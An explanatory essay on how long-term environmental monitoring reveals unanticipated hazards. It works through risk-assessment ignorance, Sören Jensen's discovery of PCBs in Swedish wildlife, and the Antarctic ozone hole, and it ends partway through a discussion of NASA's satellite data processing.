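# Long-term environmental monitoring as a detector of unanticipated hazards

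## Ignorance, surprise and what monitoring can add to risk assessment

Environmental monitoring means measuring the same things repeatedly by comparable methods. Weather services log temperature, volunteers count birds along the same routes each spring, laboratories measure pesticide residues in fish, and a few archives freeze tissue so that chemists can analyse it decades later. Most of these records have a routine purpose, such as forecasting or checking that a factory keeps to its permit, but now and then one reveals a harm that nobody in charge was looking for.

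An unanticipated hazard is a harm that the people deciding on a technology had not listed as possible, even if someone elsewhere knew of it. Some of the best-known environmental problems of the twentieth century were of this kind, including the spread of the industrial chemicals called PCBs through wildlife and the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Such discoveries are a large part of the case for keeping long-term environmental records. The strength of that case depends on what risk assessment, the usual method of looking for hazards in advance, can find.

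### What a risk assessment needs to know

A risk assessment starts from a list of things that might happen and a probability for each. The assessor multiplies the size of each harm by its probability and adds up the results. For a list of *n* outcomes with harms *c* and probabilities *p*, the total is

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, asks how well we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Knowledge of each may be good or poor, which gives four combinations. *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos* (Stirling, 2009), the Spanish translation of a 2007 article, defines them as follows.

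*Risk*, in the strict sense, is the state in which we have good knowledge of both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Stirling gives the example of airline safety in a 2010 essay in *Nature*. Airlines have flown a great many flights, the ways in which flights go wrong are familiar, and past frequencies are a fair guide to future ones.

*Uncertainty* means that the possible outcomes are clear but the evidence gives no firm basis for their probabilities. For example, everyone may agree on what flood damage is but have no sound way to say how likely it is in a particular valley. An assessor can still guess, but other guesses will be just as defensible. This usage goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

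Under *ambiguity*, people disagree about which outcomes count as harm or how to compare them, and they may still disagree after the event has happened. Regulators of genetically modified food have faced this problem, because the harm might be ecological, agronomic, economic or social, and no calculation settles which of these matters most.

*Ignorance* is the state in which some possible outcomes are unknown, so nobody can assign them a probability. Stirling's examples include the early days of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle by a route regulators had not considered.

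Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (the precautionary principle), traces the scheme to his own 1992 paper, which Stirling then elaborated. Wynne adds that under ignorance people do not even know the right questions to ask. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, says that the four states usually occur together, that other writers use the same words quite differently, and that the scheme is an aid to thought, not a taxonomy. *The concept of ignorance in a risk assessment and risk management context* instead defines ignorance as a lack of understanding of how underlying factors influence the consequences of an activity. By that definition, someone could list every outcome correctly and still be ignorant. This section uses Stirling's meaning because the unlisted outcome is the case that matters for monitoring.

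The formula distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance fairly sharply. If the list of outcomes is complete and exactly one of them will occur, even an assessor with no idea of the probabilities knows that R lies between the mildest harm on the list and the worst. That range may be wide, but a cautious government can plan for the top of it. If the list is incomplete, that upper limit no longer holds, because the missing outcome may be worse than any on the list. Leaving an outcome out has the same effect on the sum as giving it a probability of zero, even though nobody has decided that its probability is zero. Adding a line for "anything else" doesn't help much, because the assessor can guess a probability for it but has no figure for the harm to multiply it by, and no laboratory can design a test for it.

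Testing has the same limit as arithmetic, because someone must choose beforehand what each safety test will measure, known as its endpoint. Doctors once prescribed the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol (DES) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Trials in 1953 found that in certain groups of mothers the drug failed to prevent miscarriage and did harm. But a trial that follows pregnancies cannot detect a rare vaginal cancer that appears in the daughters years later. That cancer eventually led governments to ban this use of DES, some twenty to thirty years after the trials. To detect it, someone would have had to think of following the children into adult life; more patients or better statistics would not have revealed it.

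Ignorance is also hard to detect by reading the literature. In his *Nature* essay, Stirling pooled 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies and found that equally authoritative results differed by many orders of magnitude, although individual studies often reported little or no uncertainty. Anyone who compares several of those studies will at least notice that something is wrong. But if every study omits the same outcome, their results can agree perfectly, and comparing them will not reveal the omission.

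Assessors can use some properties of a substance to judge how bad an unexpected harm would be, even when they can't predict what the harm is. A chemical that breaks down slowly, spreads widely and builds up in living tissue will stay in the environment for years after people discover that it does harm. Chemists can measure all three properties before the chemical is sold. Screening out such chemicals should make future surprises less severe, but someone still has to notice any unexpected harm from the chemicals that pass, once they are in use.

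### Who is ignorant?

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), published by the European Environment Agency, collects fourteen histories of hazards that people noticed late, from X-rays and asbestos to overfishing and BSE. The editors asked a specialist on each hazard to date the first credible warning, describe what the authorities did with it, and count the costs. They then drew twelve lessons from the histories.

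*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a European Environment Agency report, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. *Institutional ignorance* means that the relevant information exists in society but decision-makers do not have it. *Societal ignorance* means that nobody has it.

The petrol additive MTBE is a clear instance of institutional ignorance. Refiners added it to petrol to replace lead, and the experts who assessed it knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. Information available at the time showed that MTBE persists in groundwater and makes drinking water taste and smell bad, but this information belonged to a different field and played almost no part in the decision. The effect of DES on the next generation is closer to societal ignorance, because it came as a complete surprise.

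Real cases often involve both kinds of ignorance. The agency names BSE as an example of societal ignorance, which is fair for the disease itself, since vets first identified it only in 1986. But the agency's own account of BSE also includes plenty of the other kind. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same evidence about scrapie, a related disease of sheep, and its possible link to a fatal human brain disease. The US Department of Agriculture decided to keep scrapie-affected animals out of human and animal food, but the British agriculture ministry did not. After BSE appeared, the ministry took about seventeen months to tell the Department of Health.

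What monitoring can add depends on whether anyone already knows of the hazard. If nobody does, a long record may supply the first sign that anything has changed, and there may be no other way to get one, because there is no expert to consult. If somebody does, it is simpler to ask them, and the agency accordingly prescribes better communication for institutional ignorance. A record can still help in that case, by showing how large the harm has become and by giving the people who warned of it evidence that officials find harder to dismiss. But the record may also fail to reach decision-makers. Data on benzene, a solvent that scientists showed in 1897 to be a bone-marrow poison, went uncollated for decades, and further measurements would have gone uncollated too.

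For societal ignorance, the agency recommends research and keeping several competing technologies in use, so that an unexpected hazard in one of them does limited harm. Asbestos, PCBs and the ozone-depleting halocarbons each came close to a global monopoly in their uses. Technological diversity limits the damage whether or not anyone detects the problem early, so it complements monitoring but also competes with it for funding.

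### The agency's lesson on monitoring, and its reservations

The first of the twelve lessons for governments is to respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty. The second is to provide "adequate long-term environmental and health monitoring and research into early warnings". Four of the remaining ten are about finding overlooked knowledge by searching for blind spots within a discipline, lowering the barriers between disciplines, checking how a technology performs under real conditions, and listening to workers and local people as well as specialists. For the decision itself, the other six are to scrutinise claimed benefits along with risks, compare alternatives, take account of different groups' values, keep regulators independent, remove institutional obstacles to action, and act when there are reasonable grounds for concern rather than analyse endlessly.

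Monitoring is one item among twelve, and missing information may not have been the main problem. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's executive director, writes in the preface to the volume by Harremoës and colleagues that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the agency's later volume of case studies, Gee likewise finds that society has a limited ability to foresee and forestall disasters, especially where powerful interests oppose action.

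The second lesson rests mostly on cases where no one kept a record. Evidence against asbestos, benzene and PCBs built up slowly and haphazardly from the nineteenth century onwards, without systematic monitoring. The European Environment Agency suspects people assumed that any serious harm would come to light by itself, in time to act on it. Clear warnings about asbestos and calls for mortality studies date from between 1898 and the 1920s, but nobody ran the studies, even though the methods needed to track workers' health already existed. The British government later made a related mistake over BSE when it reassured the public by citing an absence of evidence, though it had made no effort to collect any.

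These are good arguments for monitoring that checks an existing suspicion. By the 1920s people already suspected asbestos of killing workers, but they lacked a study to check this. The case for keeping records when nobody suspects anything needs other examples, and the agency's best-known one is awkward because researchers found the ozone hole with measurements they had made for another purpose. The agency calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous" and "hardly a reassuring reflection on the status of deliberate monitoring".

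The agency chose well-known hazards for its fourteen histories, which is a sensible way to study how governments respond to warnings. But the histories don't show how many records people kept for decades without finding a hazard, or how many alarms were false. Without those numbers, nobody can use the histories to work out what a year of open-ended monitoring is worth.

The agency concedes that critics can dismiss general research and long-term monitoring as too expensive and unfocused, and replies that the programmes must be well planned and their results reported and used. It also says that monitoring is not a panacea, because research can increase uncertainty as well as reduce it. When Canadian scientists modelled the interactions between fish species, the species became less predictable as more biological data were added. Intensive research into the crash of bird populations around the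 North American Great Lakes kept adding to the list of possible causes.

Most of the agency's histories start with an agent, such as a drug or a fibre, and ask what effects it might have. Bringing in more disciplines then lengthens the list of possible harms, which tends to favour caution. In the Great Lakes, scientists saw the effect first and had to work backwards to an agent. Each new discipline added suspected agents, and each addition weakened the case for regulating any of the others. Monitoring records that reveal an unlisted harm nearly always leave their readers in the same position, knowing that something is wrong but not yet why.

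### Kinds of monitoring and the steps from signal to action

Because asbestos and ozone support different conclusions, it helps to distinguish three kinds of monitoring. *Surveillance monitoring*, also called open-ended or question-free monitoring, covers many variables without a prior hypothesis about which will change or why. A yearly count of every bird species in a wood is an example. *Targeted monitoring* is designed to decide between stated hypotheses or to inform a stated decision, as a study of death rates among asbestos workers would have been. *Adaptive monitoring* is long-term monitoring driven by questions. Researchers revise the questions as results come in but keep the core record intact, so that figures remain comparable over decades. Ecologists disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether surveillance monitoring is worth its cost.

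A *by-product discovery* is a finding made with data or samples that people collected to answer a different question. Any of the three can produce one. A targeted programme can do so as easily as a general survey, provided that someone looks at the data that weren't needed to answer the original question.

Four steps lead from an odd reading to a ban. *Detection* is noticing that something has changed. *Identification* is working out which compound, disease or species is involved. *Attribution* is establishing the cause, and *response* is acting on it. Different people usually carry out these steps, with different tools, and the delays between steps can be far longer than detection takes. British vets had identified BSE as a new disease by 1986. The favoured explanation was that cattle had caught it from sheep with scrapie, yet experiments on whether scrapie could pass to cattle did not begin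 until 1996.

Attribution also depends on who has to be convinced. Norway accepted in 1976 that acid pollution was doing serious environmental damage and that sulphur emissions were responsible, and it needed no further monitoring to settle the matter. The United Kingdom exported much of the pollution and would have had to pay to reduce it, which gave its government reasons to doubt the causal link. Persuading that government to acknowledge the link took until 1985.

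The steps also do not always come in order. A government may restrict a suspected chemical before anyone has proved that it is the cause. The European Environment Agency defends this as legitimate precaution while the doubt lasts, but does not consider it precautionary to restrict a chemical after research has cleared it.

How much credit monitoring deserves for finding a hazard depends on why people kept the record and what else they needed to recognise the hazard. If they kept the record to check for the harm they found, the case supports targeted monitoring. If they kept it for weather forecasting or to enforce a pesticide rule, the case shows that records can have uses their keepers never planned, which is a weaker claim than that surveillance programmes find hazards. Recognising the hazard may also have required a new instrument, a theory that explained the measurements, a second record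 from elsewhere, or a persistent person with time to investigate an anomaly. If the missing piece took twenty years to arrive, the record did not provide an early warning, though it may have been indispensable.

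## Unexplained signals: how PCBs were found in a survey for DDT

In October 1964 Sören Jensen, a chemist at Stockholm University, began a survey of chlorinated pesticides in Swedish wildlife. The best known was DDT, an insecticide that came into general use after the Second World War. Extracts from pike gave the signals Jensen expected from DDT and its breakdown products, along with up to 14 others he could not explain. It took him about two years to show that the extra signals came from polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of oily industrial chemicals that nobody had been looking for in fish. He described the search in *The PCB Story*, a 1972 article in the Swedish journal *Ambio*.

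### What the instrument could and could not show

Jensen analysed his extracts with a gas chromatograph, in which a stream of gas carries a small amount of extract through a long heated tube called a column. A thin film of liquid inside the column holds back some substances more than others, so they leave at different times. The time a substance takes to pass through the column is its retention time.

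The column ended in an electron capture detector. *From PCBs to PFAS* (Eisenreich, 2024) dates James Lovelock's invention of the detector to 1958. A small radioactive source in the detector keeps a weak electric current flowing through the gas. Molecules containing chlorine readily capture free electrons, so the current dips as they pass, and a recorder draws the dip as a peak. Most natural substances hardly affect the current, so the detector can pick out traces of DDT in an animal. Rachel Carson relied mainly on visible damage to wildlife when she attacked the overuse of DDT in *Silent Spring* in 1962. According to *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring*, a later review, Lovelock's detector, coupled to gas chromatography, let other scientists confirm that DDT was everywhere.

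But a peak alone doesn't identify a substance. If pure DDT takes eleven minutes to pass through a column and an extract gives a peak at eleven minutes, the extract may contain DDT or something else that takes the same time. Retention times can rule out candidates, but they are almost no help in identifying a substance that nobody has thought to run through the column for comparison.

This weakness had already distorted the figures for DDT. Some of Jensen's unknowns left the column together with DDT or its breakdown products, and the detector registered them as a single peak. Anyone who read the whole peak as pesticide reported too much of it. If two-fifths of a peak came from something else, the reported figure would be two-thirds too high. Earlier surveys had therefore been measuring PCBs for some time and counting them as pesticide.

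Other chemists had also seen the extra peaks. Their job was to measure how much DDT a sample contained, so they understandably treated the peaks as interference that a better clean-up of the extract might remove. Jensen was doing the same job with the same kind of instrument, but he wanted to know what was causing the peaks.

### Three explanations that failed

Jensen first considered that the unknown substances might be natural, perhaps something pike make or take in with their ordinary food. In that case, pike from clean and polluted waters should contain similar amounts. He compared fish from southern and northern Sweden, and the results did not fit a natural origin.

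Organic mercury was another possible cause of the peaks. Swedish farmers had been sowing grain treated with mercury compounds to kill fungi, and birds that ate the seed were accumulating the metal. Some mercury compounds also trigger an electron capture detector. Pheasants eat seed and so had plenty of contact with the mercury. If mercury had caused the peaks, pheasant samples should have shown them clearly, but they did not.

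That left the most plausible source, the pesticides themselves. Animals convert DDT into other chlorinated compounds, and the unknowns might have been breakdown products that no chemist had yet described. To test this, Jensen needed samples from animals that lived before chlorinated pesticides were used. He obtained white-tailed eagle feathers dating back to 1888 from the Swedish Museum of Natural History. The unknowns were present in an eagle from 1942, before anyone in Sweden was using chlorinated pesticides, so they could not be products of those pesticides.

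The dates vary a little between accounts. New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966), published soon after the work, dates the oldest feathers to 1880 and the first positive result to an eagle from 1944. Jensen's argument holds with either set of dates, although 1944 leaves less time before DDT went on general sale.

The feathers also helped to rule out the other explanations. If the substance occurred naturally in eagles, it should also have appeared in the nineteenth-century feathers. Contamination from the museum's paint or storage cases should have appeared there too, since the oldest feathers had been exposed to it longest. The exact year of the first positive result is less reliable, because it depends on which eagles the museum owned and how little of the substance Jensen could detect. Still, the feathers suggested that the substance was not a pesticide and had entered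 the Baltic environment between the 1880s and the early 1940s.

The curators had kept the birds as zoological specimens and had not anticipated chemical analysis. Sweden and other countries later set up archives of frozen samples for such analysis, but in the 1960s Jensen had to rely on museum specimens.

### From mass 426 to biphenyl

Jensen used a mass spectrometer to identify the substance. This instrument gives molecules an electric charge, breaks some of them apart, and sorts the resulting ions by mass. The heaviest ions usually come from molecules that have stayed whole. In Jensen's spectra, the whole molecules had masses of 324, 358, 392 and 426, on a scale where a hydrogen atom weighs 1.

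Each mass is 34 more than the one before. Most chlorine atoms have a mass of 35, so replacing a hydrogen atom with a chlorine atom adds 35 − 1 = 34. The four masses therefore looked like those of molecules with the same skeleton but different numbers of chlorine atoms.

The pattern of lines around each mass showed how many chlorine atoms the molecule contained. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh 35 units and the rest weigh 37. A compound with several chlorine atoms therefore produces a cluster of lines two units apart, one for each number of heavier atoms its molecules can contain. With *n* chlorine atoms, the second line in the cluster is about 0.32*n* times as tall as the first. For the molecule of mass 426, the pattern indicated eight chlorine atoms.

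Jensen could then work out the skeleton. Eight chlorine atoms weigh 8 × 35 = 280. Taking them away and putting eight hydrogen atoms in their place gives

426 − 280 + 8 = 154

The same calculation works for the lighter molecules.

| Mass of molecule | Chlorine atoms | Second line relative to first | Mass with hydrogen in place of chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 | 5 | 1.6 | 324 − 175 + 5 = 154 |
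| 358 | 6 | 1.9 | 358 − 210 + 6 = 154 |
| 392 | 7 | 2.2 | 392 − 245 + 7 = 154 |
| 426 | 8 | 2.6 | 426 − 280 + 8 = 154 |

Biphenyl has a mass of 154. It consists of two rings of six carbon atoms joined by a single bond, with ten hydrogen atoms around the outside (12 × 12 + 10 = 154). Chlorine can replace any number of the ten, in 209 distinct arrangements. Four masses could therefore produce as many as 14 peaks, because two molecules with six chlorine atoms each weigh the same but may leave the column at different times if the chlorine atoms sit in different places.

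The arithmetic alone doesn't quite identify the compound, because acenaphthene, a hydrocarbon found in coal tar, also has the formula C₁₂H₁₀ and a mass of 154. A chemist needs to compare the unknown with a known sample, which was one of the things that delayed Jensen. Martin (2021), in *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants*, notes that pure standards were unavailable and that Jensen also had trouble with high "blanks", meaning signals from test runs that contain no sample. Manufacturers put PCBs in paints, plastics and rubber, so materials in the laboratory could easily contaminate the measurements.

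Later accounts often begin with eagles instead of pike. *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring* says Jensen first identified PCBs in white-tailed eagles. That is compatible with his own version, in which he detected the unexplained peaks in pike and identified them later. The conflict over dates is more serious. A timeline in the European Environment Agency's *PCBs and the precautionary principle* says Jensen found unknown molecules in 1966 and showed only in 1969 that they were PCBs. But *New Scientist* named PCBs in its issue of 15 December 1966, so 1969 can't be the date of the identification. It may be the date of the paper on DDT and PCBs in marine animals that Jensen and three colleagues published in *Nature* that year.

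By the end of 1966 Jensen had found PCBs in about 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in other fish and their spawn, and in an eagle found dead in the Stockholm archipelago. He had also found them in his own hair and in that of his wife and their five-month-old daughter. He concluded that the baby had taken them in with her mother's milk, though exposure before birth could also explain the finding. New Scientist added reports of PCBs in the air over London and Hamburg and in seals off Scotland, and presumed that the chemicals had spread throughout the world.

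### How much credit the survey deserves

Jensen's survey was targeted monitoring for a list of pesticides. PCBs weren't on the list, so their discovery was a by-product. The survey had only just begun when the peaks appeared, so it hardly counts as long-term monitoring either. The only long record involved was the museum's collection of eagles, which helped explain a signal that Jensen had already found.

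Both instruments mattered at least as much as the samples. Factories had been making PCBs commercially since 1929, and the feathers show that PCBs were in Swedish eagles by the early 1940s, so the contamination went unrecognised for some twenty years. For most of that time, chemists had no detector that could readily reveal it. Martin credits the discovery to the new availability of sensitive gas chromatography linked to mass spectrometry.

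Jensen did not think this was a good way to find pollutants. In 1972 he wrote that the accumulation of PCBs, like mercury contamination, had been discovered by accident, and that more such accidents were likely. He wanted the authorities to pay for "an unbiased search for pollutants at an early stage by systematic analysis". He suggested that systematically analysing sewage sludge might have revealed PCBs sooner. Sludge is a sensible place to look because it collects what a city washes down its drains, and chemicals that dissolve poorly in water tend to stick to it.

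This is a fairly good argument for surveillance monitoring, from someone who made his discovery without it. But a sludge programme using the same method could have been ahead of Jensen by about six years at most, since Lovelock's detector dates from 1958 and Jensen's survey from 1964. It would also have needed chemists who followed up peaks they couldn't identify. Several laboratories already had such peaks on their charts and ignored them, and they might have done the same with sludge. In effect, Jensen was asking for the explanation of unknown signals to become part of a laboratory's paid work.

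Martin thinks society has still not followed the advice. In 2021, he wrote that there were networks for tracking known contaminants but no coordinated effort to screen for new ones, although modern mass spectrometers are well suited to the work. In 2018, his own group accidentally found major new classes of PCB breakdown products while looking for fluorinated chemicals in polar bears.

Counting eagle chicks might have given an earlier warning than any chemical analysis. Helander, Bignert and Asplund (2008), in *Using Raptors as Environmental Sentinels*, calculated that monitoring white-tailed eagle breeding from earlier in the century would have revealed the effect of DDT on the Baltic population by the 1950s. The counts would have shown a harm, which Jensen's peaks did not, but they would not have revealed PCBs. Once biologists had blamed DDT for the missing chicks, they might have had little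 reason to look for a second chemical.

### What industry already knew

Evidence that PCBs could be poisonous existed well before the 1960s. In 1936 more workers in the chlorinated chemicals industry fell ill with chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and with liver damage. In 1937 experimenters produced the same two conditions in rats. Manufacturers and labour regulators learned of the concern, but policy-makers did not notice the results, and the European Environment Agency concludes that the information stayed largely within the industry. It quotes a Halowax Corporation executive who was anxious in 1937 "not to alarm the workforce".

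The agency's timeline starts even earlier, with chloracne among workers in 1899. Commercial PCBs didn't exist for another thirty years, so that case can't have involved them, but it showed that related chemicals could cause the disease.

So the ignorance about PCBs was partly institutional. The European Environment Agency's view that precaution in the 1930s would have prevented the whole legacy of contamination seems too strong. The evidence at the time came from exposed workers and experiments on rats. The obvious response was to protect workers, and nothing in the evidence suggested that PCBs were accumulating in fish and eagles. But the agency also points out that enough was known at the outset about how long PCBs persist to serve as a warning. Someone who considered the toxicity and the persistence together could have asked where the chemicals were going. There is no sign that anyone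 with the authority to act did so, and it was Jensen's measurements that showed where they had gone, although he was looking for DDT.

### From the discovery to the bans

In 1966 Jensen could show that people and wildlife were carrying PCBs, but not that the amounts harmed them. New Scientist noted that nobody knew what dose was dangerous. In 1968 rice oil containing PCBs poisoned some 1,800 people in Japan, in what became known as the Yusho incident. The European Environment Agency attributes the strong proof of harm to human health that existed by the end of the 1960s mainly to Yusho, and credits Jensen with showing that PCBs build up in the Baltic food chain. In the 1970s researchers also found high levels of PCBs in infertile seals.

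Sweden first banned some uses of PCBs about six years after the identification. Stockholm University's *In Memoriam* (2023), an obituary of Jensen, dates the ban to 1972, as do Martin and the European Environment Agency. *Spatio-temporal trends of PCBs in the Swedish freshwater environment 1981–2012* gives 1973, possibly because the law passed in one year and took effect in the next. The first ban covered open uses, such as paints and plastics, from which PCBs could easily escape. Sealed equipment was exempt until 1978, when Sweden prohibited all new uses.

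Other countries moved in similar stages. The United States restricted PCBs to totally enclosed uses under a 1976 law and banned their manufacture in 1979. In 1987 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed to end all new uses by 1989, and a 1996 European Union directive set a 2010 deadline for phasing out the rest. Old equipment continued to leak or be disposed of improperly. In January 1999 Belgian farmers were found to have fed their chickens fat mixed with PCBs, probably from illegally dumped transformers. Although Jensen had shown chemists what to look for more than thirty years earlier, the contamination was discovered only because the levels were high enough to make the chicks swell with fluid.

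Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent pollutants, in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air* gives 2028 as the treaty's target for eliminating products that contain PCBs, and reports that only about 3 million tons had been eliminated by 2015. Some manufacturers still produce PCBs unintentionally, as by-products in paint pigments and silicone rubber. Eisenreich estimates that this legal, incidental production could approach the pre-ban peak of Aroclor, the leading commercial PCB brand.

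## Readings outside the expected range: the Antarctic ozone hole

Unlike Jensen, who could not identify his signal, the scientists who measured ozone over Antarctica in the early 1980s knew what they were measuring, but some of their values looked too low to be right. By the end of 1984 British, Japanese and American scientists all had such readings, and each group had reasons to doubt them. NASA's software marked the lowest readings as suspect but did not throw them away, although many people believe it did.

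### Total ozone and the Halley record

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, where, as the American atmospheric agency NOAA explains, it shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light. *Total ozone* is the amount in the whole column of air above a place, and scientists measure it in Dobson units. One unit would form a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure, so 300 units, a common value, would form a layer three millimetres thick.

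The unit takes its name from G. M. B. Dobson, who designed the spectrophotometer that observers have used as their standard since the 1930s. It compares two ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly than the other. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio of their intensities at the ground, and L₀ the same quantity above the atmosphere. Leaving aside the light that air scatters, total ozone X is

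X = (L₀ − L) / (aμ)

Here *a* is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths, and μ is the length of the sunlight's path through the ozone divided by the length of a vertical path. Thin haze or a dirty lens dims both wavelengths about equally, so it hardly changes L. Observers on the ground can't measure L₀ directly, but can calculate it from readings taken with the sun at different heights.

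In 1956, British observers began using one of these instruments at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast at 76° south. They were preparing for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of measurements. They measured ozone to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates, not to look for chemical damage.

Halley's first spring readings, in September and October 1956, were about 150 units lower than Dobson expected. He knew how ozone varied over Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and had assumed that Halley would follow the same curve six months later. In a 1968 paper that the British Antarctic Survey reproduces, he recalled suspecting the observer or the instrument, and accepting the readings only when the same pattern returned a year later. The low readings had a natural cause. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds around Antarctica, keeps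 ozone-rich air out until well into spring, when the vortex breaks up.

The Survey published these figures, in Dobson units, to answer people who claim that the ozone hole already existed in 1956:

| Month | Expected from Spitsbergen | Usual at Halley, 1956–75 | Halley, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 470 | 300 | 155 |
| October | 450 | 300 | 149 |
| November | 400 | 330 | 181 |
| December | 350 | 350 | 260 |
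| March | 280 | 280 | 245 |

The first two columns of figures show the natural difference between the poles that Dobson described. The gap between the last two columns opened after 1976, when October ozone began to fall by around 3 per cent a year.

### What scientists expected

By then, scientists had identified ozone loss as a possible harm. In 1974 F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two members of NASA's ozone group, recall that scientists expected to see the effect first at about 40 kilometres, where ozone varies little naturally. There isn't much ozone at that height, so they expected total ozone to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, too little to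 show up in the data for ten years or more.

The British contribution to UNEP's *Summary of recent research results relevant to the World Plan of Action* (1981) estimated the ozone loss so far at 2.5 per cent at an altitude of 40 kilometres and 0.65 per cent in total. It forecast that if CFC production stayed at its 1979 level, the total loss would not reach 2 per cent until about 2000. Forecasts of the eventual loss had been falling, and the latest was about a third of the 1979 forecast.

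These numbers came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, the 1985 paper that announced the discovery, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin pointed out that the models described conditions at 30° north and that people often accepted the results as global by default. Assessors had listed ozone loss as a hazard and estimated its size, but none had listed a large loss confined to one season over one continent.

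### How the British found the decline

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey as a young physicist in 1977. In an oral-history interview, Norton's *Jon Shanklin* (1999), he described a backlog of observations that the Survey had lacked the staff to process. Farman and Hamilton (1975) had already published the older readings in *Measurements of atmospheric ozone at the Argentine Islands and Halley Bay, 1957-72*. A review then found that the Survey had used inconsistent values of L₀ for its instruments, and *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) reported a recalculated, consistent series. Shanklin therefore had a sound baseline from before the decline, followed by about ten years of raw data.

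Shanklin began comparing recent ozone readings with those from earlier years for an open day. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, by the British research funder UKRI, people were worried that spray cans and the exhaust of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, would damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely and wanted to reassure visitors by showing that ozone had not changed. However, the recent October values were lower than those from the earlier years.

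His head of section, Joseph Farman, was not impressed at first. October ozone depends on when the vortex breaks up, which varies from year to year, so a low October value proves little. Earlier work at the Survey had identified the southern autumn, when ozone is steadiest, as the best time to look for a trend. This was statistically sensible, but it drew attention away from the only season in which ozone was falling.

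Shanklin kept working through the backlog, and each October he added made it less likely that the low readings were due to chance. He had also checked the old spectrophotometer at Halley against a new one, which he took there in the southern summer of 1981–82, mainly so that the Survey could begin overhauling its instruments in turn. He ran the two side by side for a fortnight, and they agreed. By November 1984 he had written a draft that convinced Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner. Farman then wanted an explanation to publish with the data.

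The seasonal pattern was evidence against a faulty instrument. An error in the calibration constant L₀ changes the ozone reading by an amount that depends on the height of the sun. The sun is as low in autumn as in spring, so such an error should also have affected the March readings, which had hardly changed. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal fault either, and the decline in ozone continued even though the observers changed every two years.

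Shanklin thought the backlog may even have helped reveal the decline, because he was comparing Octobers a decade apart. Someone who processed each year's readings as they arrived would have compared them mainly with recent ones. October ozone was falling by 3 per cent a year, or about nine Dobson units, and a drop that small is easy to put down to weather.

In May 1985, Farman and colleagues reported in *Nature* that October ozone at Halley, once about 300 units, had dropped below 200 in 1983. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) put the spring loss at about 30 per cent since roughly 1975, with no such loss in other seasons. That is about thirty times the forecast rate, although the forecast was for a global, year-round average. Farman's team reported that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, and suggested that extreme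 cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. In one graph, they plotted CFC concentrations upside down so that the curve followed the fall in ozone. Shanklin later conceded that the team had adjusted the axis to make the curves match.

### What NASA's software did with low readings

NASA had been measuring Antarctic ozone from space since 1970. Its Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS), which mapped ozone worldwide. Yet three researchers using a ground instrument published the low values first. This seemed odd, and an explanation spread that NASA's computers had rejected the low readings.

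The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story's origin and reported what he found in a letter in the IMS Bulletin, *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He had heard a version that blamed "robust" statistics, methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Colleagues knew the story but could give him no facts, so he wrote to Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters replied that the myth began when a colleague who did not work on the ozone data gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

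The software did have a lower limit because of how a satellite measures ozone. TOMS recorded ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. That light depends on the height of the ozone as well as its amount, and very different vertical arrangements can fit nearly the same measurements, so a program has to start with assumptions about the arrangement. NASA's program used 21 standard profiles, built from balloon, rocket and ground measurements, with totals from 200 to 650 units. It calculated how much ozone would produce the observed light if the atmosphere resembled one of those profiles. Far below 200 units, it had no suitable profile for comparison.

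The program flagged very low ozone readings as possibly unreliable. McPeters gave the limit as 180 units and said nobody had reliably reported a lower value before 1983. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and a few were always bad because of encoding or transmission errors. Random noise was also worse when the sun was low. Flagging implausible values was a reasonable precaution, but the sun is always low over Antarctica in early spring, so a real loss of ozone there would look much like the errors the flag was meant to catch.

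The program did not delete the flagged readings, and this made the repair fairly easy. NASA's team extended the set of profiles downwards by continuing the trend between the two lowest. If P₂₅₀ and P₂₀₀ are the amounts of ozone at some height in the profiles for 250 and 200 units, the estimate for a total of 150 is

P₁₅₀ = P₂₀₀ − (P₂₅₀ − P₂₀₀) = 2P₂₀₀ − P₂₅₀

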